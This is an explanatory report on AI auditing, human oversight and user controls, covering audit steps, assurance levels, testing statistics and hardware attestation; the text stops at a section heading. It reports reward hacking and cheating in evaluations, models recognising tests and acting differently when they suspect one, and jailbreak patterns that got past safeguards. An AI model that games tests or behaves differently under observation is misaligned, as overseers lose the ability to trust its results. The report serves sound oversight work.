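# AI auditing, human oversight and understandable user controls

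## What are auditing, human oversight and user controls meant to do?

AI auditing, human oversight and user controls are three ways to check and direct AI systems. In an audit, an outside party examines a system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Under human oversight, a person watches what the system produces and can step in. User controls are the settings, buttons and instructions that let people limit, steer or stop a system. All three are relevant to everyday software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans, and to the most capable general-purpose models.

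Auditing, human oversight and user controls have different purposes. Because policies often mention them together, people can easily mistake them for stronger and weaker versions of the same safeguard. An example from public administration illustrates the differences.

### A city benefits office

A hypothetical city office pays housing support and receives 10,000 claims a month. A model bought from a software company compares each claim with tax and employment records, gives it a score, and puts the 500 highest-scoring claims in a queue for possible investigation. Payment on those claims waits until a caseworker opens the file and decides whether to investigate or let the claim through. A clerk runs the system from day to day, and claimants follow their cases on the city's website. Once a year an outside auditor examines the model and how the office uses it.

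The office and its figures are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Suzanne Blake reports in Newsweek's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses food-assistance cases and flags possible problems. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a set of worked examples for the AI Act (the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence), includes a system very like the invented one, in which software flags a benefit application and a human case handler takes over. The Commission classes this system as high-risk, so the Act's rules on human oversight apply to it. It reasons that a flag already affects applicants by determining who faces extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or a possible refusal.

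Under the AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the software company in the example is the provider because it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The city is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes is not a deployer, so a claimant who asks a chatbot for help with the form has none of a deployer's duties. The distinction matters whenever something goes wrong, because the provider knows how the model works and can change it, while the deployer knows the claimants and decides how many files a caseworker must get through in a day.

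### Audit, evaluation and verification

People use "audit" loosely for almost any test of an AI system. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an audit more strictly as a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. Those requirements must be set before the audit starts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, emphasises what an audit provides to other people. In its definition, a qualified party examines the activities, records, technologies and claims of an organisation, called the auditee, to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it.

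Verification and evaluation are narrower activities that supply an audit with evidence. Verification establishes whether a specific claim is true. Suppose the software company states that nine in ten flagged files contain a real discrepancy. The auditor can compare last month's 500 flagged files with payslips, and if 450 contain a discrepancy, the claim is true. ISO and IEC use "verification" for claims about past events or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about a future use. A promise that the model will work equally well in a town full of seasonal workers calls for validation, which can show only that the promise is plausible.

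Evaluation means measuring what a system does, whether or not anyone has said anything about it. The auditor might check by hand a sample of the 9,500 claims that the model let through, and estimate that 300 of the 9,500 also contain a discrepancy. In that case the model catches 450 of 750 faulty claims, or 60 per cent. The company's figure of nine in ten is still correct, because it covers only the claims that the model flagged. To decide whether the system is good enough, the auditor also needs a criterion, such as a contract term requiring the model to catch three-quarters of faulty claims. The model fails by that criterion but would pass if the target were one half. A reader who does not know the criteria therefore learns little from a clean audit report.

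An audit's conclusion also means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly the auditor checked. An auditor who independently chooses which files to examine has to trust the company much less than one who reads the company's own summary of its tests. An assurance level indicates how much confidence the conclusion deserves and what the reader must still take on trust. In the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI companies, auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them, while auditors at the highest level can rule out serious deception by the company.

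Then there is the matter of who does the checking. ISO/IEC distinguish three positions:

- A first-party check is one that an organisation carries out on itself or on its own product. If the software company hires a consultant and controls the work, the check is still first-party, even though the consultant belongs to another firm.
- A second-party check comes from somebody with a user's interest in the product. The city testing the model before it signs the contract is an example. ISO and IEC also put consumer groups here, and regulators who enforce product laws on the public's behalf, which may surprise readers who think of a regulator as the model of an outsider.
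- A third-party check comes from a person or body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

The labels depend on what is being examined. The city is a second party when it tests the vendor's model, but a first party when it reviews how its own caseworkers handle flagged claims, however rigorous the review. ISO and IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and treat impartiality, or objectivity about the outcome, as a separate property. An independent auditor may therefore still have reasons to please a client.

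There are two arguments for using a third party. First, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that, compared with purely internal review, outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. Second, an audit offers an alternative to publishing everything and letting the public judge. Brundage and colleagues argue that many details that bear on safety and security are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. An auditor can examine the confidential material and publish only a conclusion, though the public then has to trust the auditor.

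### The person who reviews

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own data protection authority, defines human oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. By that definition, someone who receives a copy of every decision but cannot change any of them is not overseeing the system.

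Two arrangements are common. With a human in the loop, a person must approve or decide before the system's output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The caseworker is in the loop, since no investigation opens without a caseworker's decision. If the city let the system send letters asking claimants for more payslips, while a supervisor watched a dashboard and could halt the mailing, the supervisor would be on the loop. The letters would go out if the supervisor did nothing, whereas no investigation opens if the caseworker does nothing.

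A single system can contain both arrangements, as well as steps that involve no human. In the benefits office, the caseworker controls the investigation, but the payment stops as soon as the model flags a case, before anyone has looked at the file. An official who says that "a human makes every decision" would be right about investigations but wrong about the delay in payment, which may be what harms a family with rent to pay.

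An override is a reviewer's decision to replace or reject the system's output, as when the caseworker rejects the model's flag and releases the payment. The opposite risk is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to overlook a problem the system did not flag, when other evidence points the other way. A caseworker shows this bias by opening an investigation even though payslips in the file explain the discrepancy, or by passing over an obvious forgery because the model did not flag it. Under the AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output.

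Under Article 14, the provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of these provisions, argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. In the benefits office, for example, the software company can add a warning to the screen, but the city sets the caseworker's quota.

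### Controls that people can use

A control interface consists of the settings, prompts, buttons and written instructions that a person uses to limit, direct or stop an AI system. For the clerk in the benefits office, it might include the cut-off score above which the model flags a claim, a switch that excludes one category of claim, and a way to pause the model. For the claimant, it might be a form for correcting a wrong employment record and a button that brings in a person. A notice explaining why the payment is late is useful, but it is not a control unless the claimant can act on it.

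Article 14 calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The main difficulty is making sure that state is safe. If the clerk pauses the model and every half-processed claim freezes with its payment on hold, stopping the system leaves several hundred households worse off. A safe halt would send those claims to the manual queue. The clerk, who has probably never seen the software's code, needs to know before pressing the button which of the two will happen.

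### Why one cannot stand in for another

Auditing, human oversight and user controls address different failures. Auditing is meant to catch false claims that organisations make about their systems. Human oversight is meant to let someone, such as a caseworker, catch a system's mistakes about a particular person. User controls are meant to give people who work with a system, or live with its decisions, a way to direct or stop it. It is tempting to let whichever safeguard is already in place substitute for the others.

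The auditor in the example confirmed that nine in ten flags are correct. The other tenth are 50 households a month whose payments stopped even though their claims were in order. Even an honest and competent audit does not help them, because it happens once a year and measures rates, while they need someone to review their files this week.

Caseworkers, by contrast, see individual files but can miss patterns across them. Suppose 40 of those 50 households include someone with two employers, because the model handles overlapping wages badly. If ten caseworkers share the queue, each sees and clears about four such files among the 50 they review that month. No single caseworker has much reason to suspect a pattern, and 40 more files arrive the next month. Caseworkers never see the 300 faulty claims that the model didn't flag. Someone has to pool the records to find the first problem and check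 unflagged claims to find the second, which is an auditor's kind of work. The EDPS argues that human oversight alone cannot fully address flaws inherent in a system, and that relying on it as the last safeguard risks lending legitimacy to a defective one. It also wants regular external audits of the oversight itself, including how far reviewers rely uncritically on the system's output.

User controls matter most when something breaks between audits. Suppose the tax office sends the wrong year's income file one Monday, and the model flags 3,000 claims by noon. The next audit is not until spring, and caseworkers can override flags only one at a time, more slowly than new ones arrive. The clerk needs to be able to pause the system. But a pause button helps only when somebody has noticed a problem, and the mishandling of people with two employers would never have caused such an obvious surge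 in flags.

Auditing, human oversight and user controls also depend on one another. The auditor can measure how often caseworkers disagree with the model only if the interface logs their overrides. The caseworker needs a screen that shows the payslips as well as the score. Even together, the three don't settle whether the city should score its claimants at all. The EDPS holds that a system that violates the law or fundamental rights should be prohibited, and that human intervention after the fact is no remedy. Brundage and colleagues similarly see auditing as a complement to a company's internal safety work and outside regulation, not a replacement for either.

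### Agents and new laws in 2026

In the benefits office the model only sorts files. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, files or payments, could also write to the employer, read the reply, recalculate the award and change the payment. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI systems increasingly make consequential decisions autonomously. The more steps an agent takes by itself, the fewer occasions a caseworker has to look at the file. Developers can restore some of these occasions with approval prompts, which make the system wait for the user to allow or refuse an action. But a prompt before every step would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so somebody has to decide which steps are worth a person's attention.

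A person who uses a general-purpose agent at home to book travel or sort out bills has no caseworker or clerk, so they have to give the instructions, review the results and find the stop button themselves. Much also depends on the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and on whether its safety statements are true, which users cannot check themselves.

Legislators have begun to act on that last problem. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 at the earliest, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California has ordered the creation of a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

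## What does an independent AI auditor do, step by step?

The auditor of the benefits office could compare flagged claims with payslips. An auditor of a frontier developer has a harder job, because the company's model can do thousands of different things and changes often, and much of the evidence about its safety is in private records. There is no settled procedure yet, but Brundage and colleagues propose one that draws on finance, aviation and other industries. The invented case below follows its main steps.

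Suppose a developer has just released a model and makes two claims. The first is that the model's safeguards stop members of the public from using it to break into a company's computer network. The second is that the developer never releases a model until its head of safety has signed off on the final test results.

### Agreeing on claims, criteria and scope

The auditor first restates each claim so that evidence could contradict it. For the safeguards, the two sides agree on a trial in which ten experienced testers each spend 40 hours with the model and a practice network. The claim fails if any of them breaks into the network with the model's help. For the release rule, they agree that the signature for each of the six models released in the past year must be dated after the last test result. The auditor records both criteria before seeing any results, so that neither side can change them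 later.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply laws, industry standards and good practice as well as the company's own claims. Otherwise, a developer could make its audit easy by claiming very little. Their example is a company that says only that it thought about safety before release. The public would learn almost nothing from an audit that confirmed this. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet produced an accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier AI.

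The contract then sets the scope. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse
- unintended behaviour by the system
- theft or sabotage of models and data
- harms that grow out of people's use of AI, such as emotional dependence

They exclude slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. The invented audit covers only a small part of the misuse category, and the auditor has to state this in the report. The auditor also needs freedom to widen the inquiry. If a tester accidentally finds a way to read other customers' conversations, a narrow contract shouldn't prevent the auditor from investigating it.

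### What each kind of access can support

Next, the auditor negotiates access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access opens them fully, including the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The paper uses "outside-the-box" for access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

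| Access | A claim it can support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | These testers, using these methods, found no way past the safeguards | Failures that nobody thought to try |
| Some or all model internals | A search inside the model found no sign of a hidden ability | Whether the public uses the same model, with the same settings |
| Training and test records | The developer reported all its test results, including the bad ones | Whether the records are complete |
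| Governance records | The head of safety signed before release | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Staff interviews | Employees follow the written rule in practice | What employees don't know or won't say |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that auditors should at least be able to query the system, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. They show what it does, rather than what the writer of a document believed or intended. But no auditor can try every input, so the results depend heavily on who chose the questions. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

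When the model fails to carry out an attack through the public product, the auditor also can't tell why. The model may be unable to break into a network, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. The auditor therefore asks for a version without the refusal training and for a way to switch off the filters. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still classes this as black-box access, because the auditor sees only the model's output. If this version easily breaks into the practice network, only the safeguards protect the public, and the auditor has reason to test them much harder.

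Deeper access helps auditors find faults that rarely show in a model's outputs, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. Charnock and colleagues doubt that more documents can make up for a lack of such access. They also describe a risk to the developer, since an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible next words may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. One remedy is to keep the weights on the developer's servers and let the auditor run analyses through a controlled connection. Brundage and colleagues want such arrangements to protect the auditor too, by preventing the developer from watching or influencing the tests.

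Time limits what an auditor can do. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025. They write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, rerun failed ones, or read many extra documents.

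Researchers disagree about how to label an auditor's level of access. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model on the evaluator's own examples as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A useful audit report therefore lists what the auditor could actually do. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations, but, as the title suggests, such a commitment proves little by itself.

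### Gathering records and running tests

While the testers work on the model, the rest of the audit team reads test logs, release approvals and incident reports. Five of the six approvals were signed properly, but the head of safety signed the sixth two days before the last test finished. Interviews can show whether this was a slip or the usual practice under deadline pressure. If the developer had refused to hand over the approvals without good reason, Brundage and colleagues would want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

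For the technical work, the auditor can check the developer's tests, design new ones, or do both. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, calls the first function confirmation and the second robustness.

To confirm a developer's results, an assessor can rerun its tests. The Forum recommends focusing on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. Rerunning a test can expose a coding error or a score that depends on the exact wording of a question, but it requires a nearly identical model and the original instructions and scoring rules. It can't show whether the test was worth running, so an assessor reviews the method to judge that, asking, for example, whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. An assessor may also review the developer's whole argument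 from test results to the decision to release. The Forum cautions that this kind of review relies on documents that describe how safeguards should work, which may differ from how they perform.

In robustness work, assessors use their own methods. The ten testers in the invented audit try to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would, which the Forum calls adversarial testing. They need the model with its real safeguards switched on. Other assessors do more open-ended testing, looking for dangerous abilities that the developer's tests were not designed to find. The results depend on the assessors' skill, and the Forum acknowledges that even expert teams can miss a new method of attack.

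The Forum's third function is supplementation, in which outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff. For example, a biologist might design a test of dangerous biological knowledge for the company's internal use. That may improve the test, but if the company controls the work, it is still a first-party check in ISO/IEC terms and gives the public no independent assurance.

In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, they expect to be most informative, and share only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues instead start from what a sceptical outsider would need to see. The Forum's report expressly excludes broader AI auditing, so its three functions are best read as a list of the technical work an audit might draw on.

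### Corrections, the report and withdrawal

Nine of the ten testers fail to break into the practice network. The tenth succeeds by dividing the attack into harmless-looking requests and spreading them over separate conversations, so the safeguards claim fails under the agreed criterion.

The auditor sends the draft findings to the developer, which replies that the tenth tester's account was using last month's filter. The logs confirm this. The tester tries again for another 40 hours with the current filter and fails, so the auditor changes the finding. The developer also defends the early signature, arguing that the head of safety already knew how the last test would turn out. That may be true, but it doesn't change the date, so the auditor keeps the finding and prints the developer's reply beside it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to respond like this at fixed points and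 on the record, because informal pressure could otherwise change the outcome. Arbitration would settle any remaining disputes.

The final report gives the scope, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any recommendations. It also lists what the auditor did not examine, and why. Failed attempts cannot prove that another attempt would fail, so the conclusion describes what the testers tried and for how long. Under the proposal, the board and senior executives receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The public gets a summary, which the auditor confirms is fair.

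The auditor recommends that the company's release software block a release until both the results and the signature are in place, and returns three months later to check that it does. Companies may also fix problems before the report comes out, which is good for safety, but readers will learn about the original fault only if the auditor keeps it in the report.

Then the developer gives the model a new tool that lets it run commands on a user's computer. None of the testers had that tool, so the auditor withdraws the conclusion about the safeguards until new tests are complete. The finding about the six earlier releases still stands. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse whenever an important assumption stops being true. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the model's everyday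 behaviour automatically. But a developer may adjust its model every week, and there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

### Why audit the whole company?

An audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The company has other models. The public version may have strong safeguards while employees use a more capable one with fewer restrictions.
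- The settings change after the test. A new tool or a looser filter can alter the risk even though the underlying model stays the same.
- Safe parts combine badly. In the invented audit, each of the tenth tester's requests looked harmless by itself.
- The company protects its product better than its secrets. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

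For these reasons they want the lead auditor to examine three areas together: models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and governance. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so if the developer cannot account for a large share of its chips' working time, it may have trained or used a model the auditor has never seen. Governance records and interviews help the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a safety report written under pressure to meet a launch date deserves a closer reading.

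Auditing a whole company is expensive and slow, and existing methods offer limited help. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) found that few resources for evaluating AI cover both how a system is built and deployed and the outcomes it produces. An auditor who looks only at process may approve a company that follows its rules and still ships a dangerous model. Testing only outcomes is also unreliable, because a good result may have been luck.

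### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A company can do badly at any level; for example, an auditor could report with high assurance that its safeguards are poor.

An **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit takes a few weeks to a few months and focuses on one system. The auditor queries several versions of the model, switches filters on and off, reads a limited set of internal documents and interviews some key staff. This can reveal dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap between a policy and the company's documents. The auditor largely trusts the company's statements, including those about how it trained the model, and could easily miss an undisclosed system. The paper's very rough cost estimate is $300,000 to $600,000.

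**AAL-2, moderate assurance,** takes months at least and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor gets grey-box access to one or more important systems, samples training and test logs, repeats some of the developer's tests, interviews staff from several departments, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. An audit at this level can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. The invented audit's work on signatures is at this level, though its few weeks of model testing look more like AAL-1.

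At **AAL-3, high assurance,** auditors work with the company for several years. They have white-box access to every model, may examine any decision, and follow major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track the company's computing power closely enough to detect large undisclosed training runs. They should uncover most of what the company tries to hide, but they still have to trust that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

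**AAL-4, very high assurance,** would allow rival governments to rely on the result even if they expected the company to cheat at every opportunity. Several independent teams would monitor the company continuously, inspect its buildings at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The auditors would take very little on trust, mainly that nobody has invented an unknown way around the checks or found a flaw in well-studied encryption. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could each cost several million dollars a year.

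When Brundage and colleagues published the scale in January 2026, only AAL-1 matched existing practice, and only for a handful of assessments. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and thought neither was possible before 2027. Researchers are working on the missing technology. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could verify AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI.

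Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have since been expanding their work with outside evaluators. However, more access to models does not by itself raise the assurance level. Charnock and colleagues have a separate scale, AL1 to AL3, that describes only what an evaluator receives. An evaluator with full AL3 access to one model for five weeks might learn a great deal about it and still not know that the company has another model.

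### Do audits become box-ticking?

The main objection to these audits is that a company can learn to pass them without becoming safer. Once the ten-tester trial is the accepted standard, developers have a reason to train their filters against the attacks those testers usually try. Governance checks are even easier to satisfy, since a head of safety can sign off on time without reading the results. Such audits could be worse than none if they reassure customers and regulators. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites New York City's audit law for hiring tools as one that seems to have been too narrow in scope to change much.

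The speed of AI development adds to the problem. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A checklist that made sense when a committee started writing it may miss the most serious risk by the time it is finished.

Brundage and colleagues accept that this could happen, and note that financial auditors have long struggled with too much attention to procedure. They propose that standards set the goals of an audit and let the methods change. For instance, a standard might require auditors to establish whether safeguards withstand a determined attacker, without prescribing ten testers or 40 hours. Auditors would choose their own methods and keep some tests secret. Brundage and colleagues also suggest planting distinctive text in the test material, so that auditors can later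 detect whether a developer has trained a model on it.

Giving auditors this freedom also creates the risk that a company will shop around for a lenient one. The authors recognise this and propose an independent body that would inspect auditors and could remove their accreditation. This body could give a second auditor the same access and check whether the two reach the same conclusion. The proposal is reasonable but depends heavily on the inspecting body. Without such a body, a customer reading two favourable reports has little way of knowing which auditor tried hard to find a problem.

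## How much can tests and technical proofs establish?

By the end of the hypothetical audit, none of the ten testers had defeated the developer's current safeguards, but ten is a small sample. Statistical methods can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate from a run of clean tests, but only under certain conditions, which tests of AI systems often don't meet.

### The rule of three

If a system fails in a fraction p of all uses, n independent, randomly chosen tests will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 300 such tests would all pass only about 5 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. An auditor who sees all 300 tests pass can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent. For any large n, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is close to 3/n, a result called the rule of three.

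| Tests, all clean | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, not estimates. A system that passes 300 tests may never fail, but passing them doesn't rule out 10,000 failures a day. Whether that is good enough depends on the kind of failure, since 10,000 wrong drug doses are far more serious than 10,000 clumsy summaries. The same arithmetic applies to tests of people, for example when an auditor plants errors in a caseworker's queue and counts how many the caseworker misses.

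Readers can't work out any limit without knowing the number of tests. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra omitted the number of test items in an internal benchmark for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Readers also need to know how many times the developer ran the test. According to Fortune, re-running evaluations under different conditions to get higher scores is a known practice in the industry. If a system fails 1 per cent of the time and its developer runs 20 separate batches of 300 tests each, the chance that at least one batch has no failures is about 63 per cent. Publishing only that batch would make the system look better than it is.

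### Attackers and new users

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions are closer to ten tests than to 300. If an auditor draws the sample when most customers want help with emails, the result is little evidence of how the system will perform for a hospital that signs up a month later.

Attackers break the assumptions more thoroughly because they look for inputs that make the system fail. They can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

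An attacker who finds one way past a model's safeguards may be able to reuse it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators published in May, describes an example. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built a tool that kept applying the pattern even after the safeguards blocked a request. Measuring the failure rate on ordinary requests would not have revealed this weakness.

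### Does the test measure the right thing?

Even a large, representative sample doesn't help if the score measures something other than what the test is meant to measure. One cause is reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. OpenAI's guidance gives an example from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then read the records and found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

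In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported cheating in all the institute's evaluations of cyber capability. A model can also score too high because the answers were in its training data, or too low because it refused the task or a missing file made the task impossible. An auditor who sees only the final score can't detect these problems, so OpenAI recommends that evaluators review samples of the model's work in every assessment.

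### Tools and budget

An agent's score also depends on its harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around the model. An agent that loses track of its earlier steps may fail a long task that it would finish if the harness stored those steps better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the record of its work and kept the relevant parts.

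A model's score also depends on its budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In one of the institute's cyber evaluations, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should present such a score as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an agent breaks into a network once in twenty attempts and each attempt costs $50, a break-in costs $1,000 on average. Many criminals could afford that, even though the agent may look weak from its success rate.

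The right way to set up a test depends on the claim it is meant to support. To find out how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator should give it the best tools and budget that a capable user would have. To compare two models, the evaluator should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even if that understates what one of them can do. To test safeguards, the evaluator should simulate attackers with the same skill and resources as those the safeguards are meant to stop.

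The UK institute's latest cyber results show how much such conditions matter. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no planted way in. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

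By the same reasoning as the rule of three, twelve successes in twelve runs imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent under the conditions of the test. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public product. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So although the results are strong evidence of the models' capabilities, they are weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the models against a defended company, and more runs of the same test would not change that.

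### Models that recognise a test

A model that can distinguish a test from real use may behave better in the test. An auditor can't solve this by running more tests of the same kind, because the model may detect all of them.

Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose if it had a reason to. Its testers led the model to understand that high scores might cause OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But according to OpenAI's guidance, Apollo also read the model's written reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. The result may therefore not show how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test.

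OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model, has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. OpenAI added a clarification a few days after publication, stating that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

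An AI agent can work out where it is being tested. The AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a closed test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model's answers can also depend on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied the apparent identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer apparent employees of AI labs more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so auditors have lost one way of noticing the problem.

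Experts disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling real conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, so an auditor would probably need both samples of real conversations and tests that look for problems in advance.

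### Results expire

A test result applies to one version of a system at one time. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model then succeeded in 6 of 10.

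Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer version was better at this task. If the two were equally good, luck alone would give the newer one a lead at least that large nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had managed, which is better evidence of a real change. By December, two other models had broken into the much harder Zero Energy network, so anyone still relying on the April result would have badly underestimated the risk.

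Test results can go out of date even when the model stays the same, because attackers improve. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated technique for generating attacks that can get past the best-defended systems. A company can learn little from a safeguard test that predates the technique about how well its product would withstand these attacks.

### Commitments and hardware attestation

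The model in use can change without the auditor's knowledge. The developer could update it the day after the audit, or a company that passes requests between customers and developers could substitute a cheaper model. Technical verification can help detect these changes.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic commitment. The developer runs the model's weights through a mathematical function that produces a short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint. Changing even one weight would produce a different fingerprint, and finding another set of weights with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. The auditor can record the fingerprint of the model under test. But the published fingerprint alone doesn't show which model is answering customers.

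Hardware attestation is meant to show what a particular computer is running. noze's company blog post *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes a design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs in 2025 and called an early sketch. In this design, a security chip measures each piece of software as the machine starts, and a separate server releases cryptographic keys only if the measurements match the expected values.

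With attestation, the auditor has to trust the hardware. noze notes that Nvidia, whose chips run many of the largest models, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the H100 chip's confidential-computing protection. This is a serious gap if the auditor suspects the company being audited, which may own the building and have plenty of time alone with the machines.

### FlashProve and provable inference

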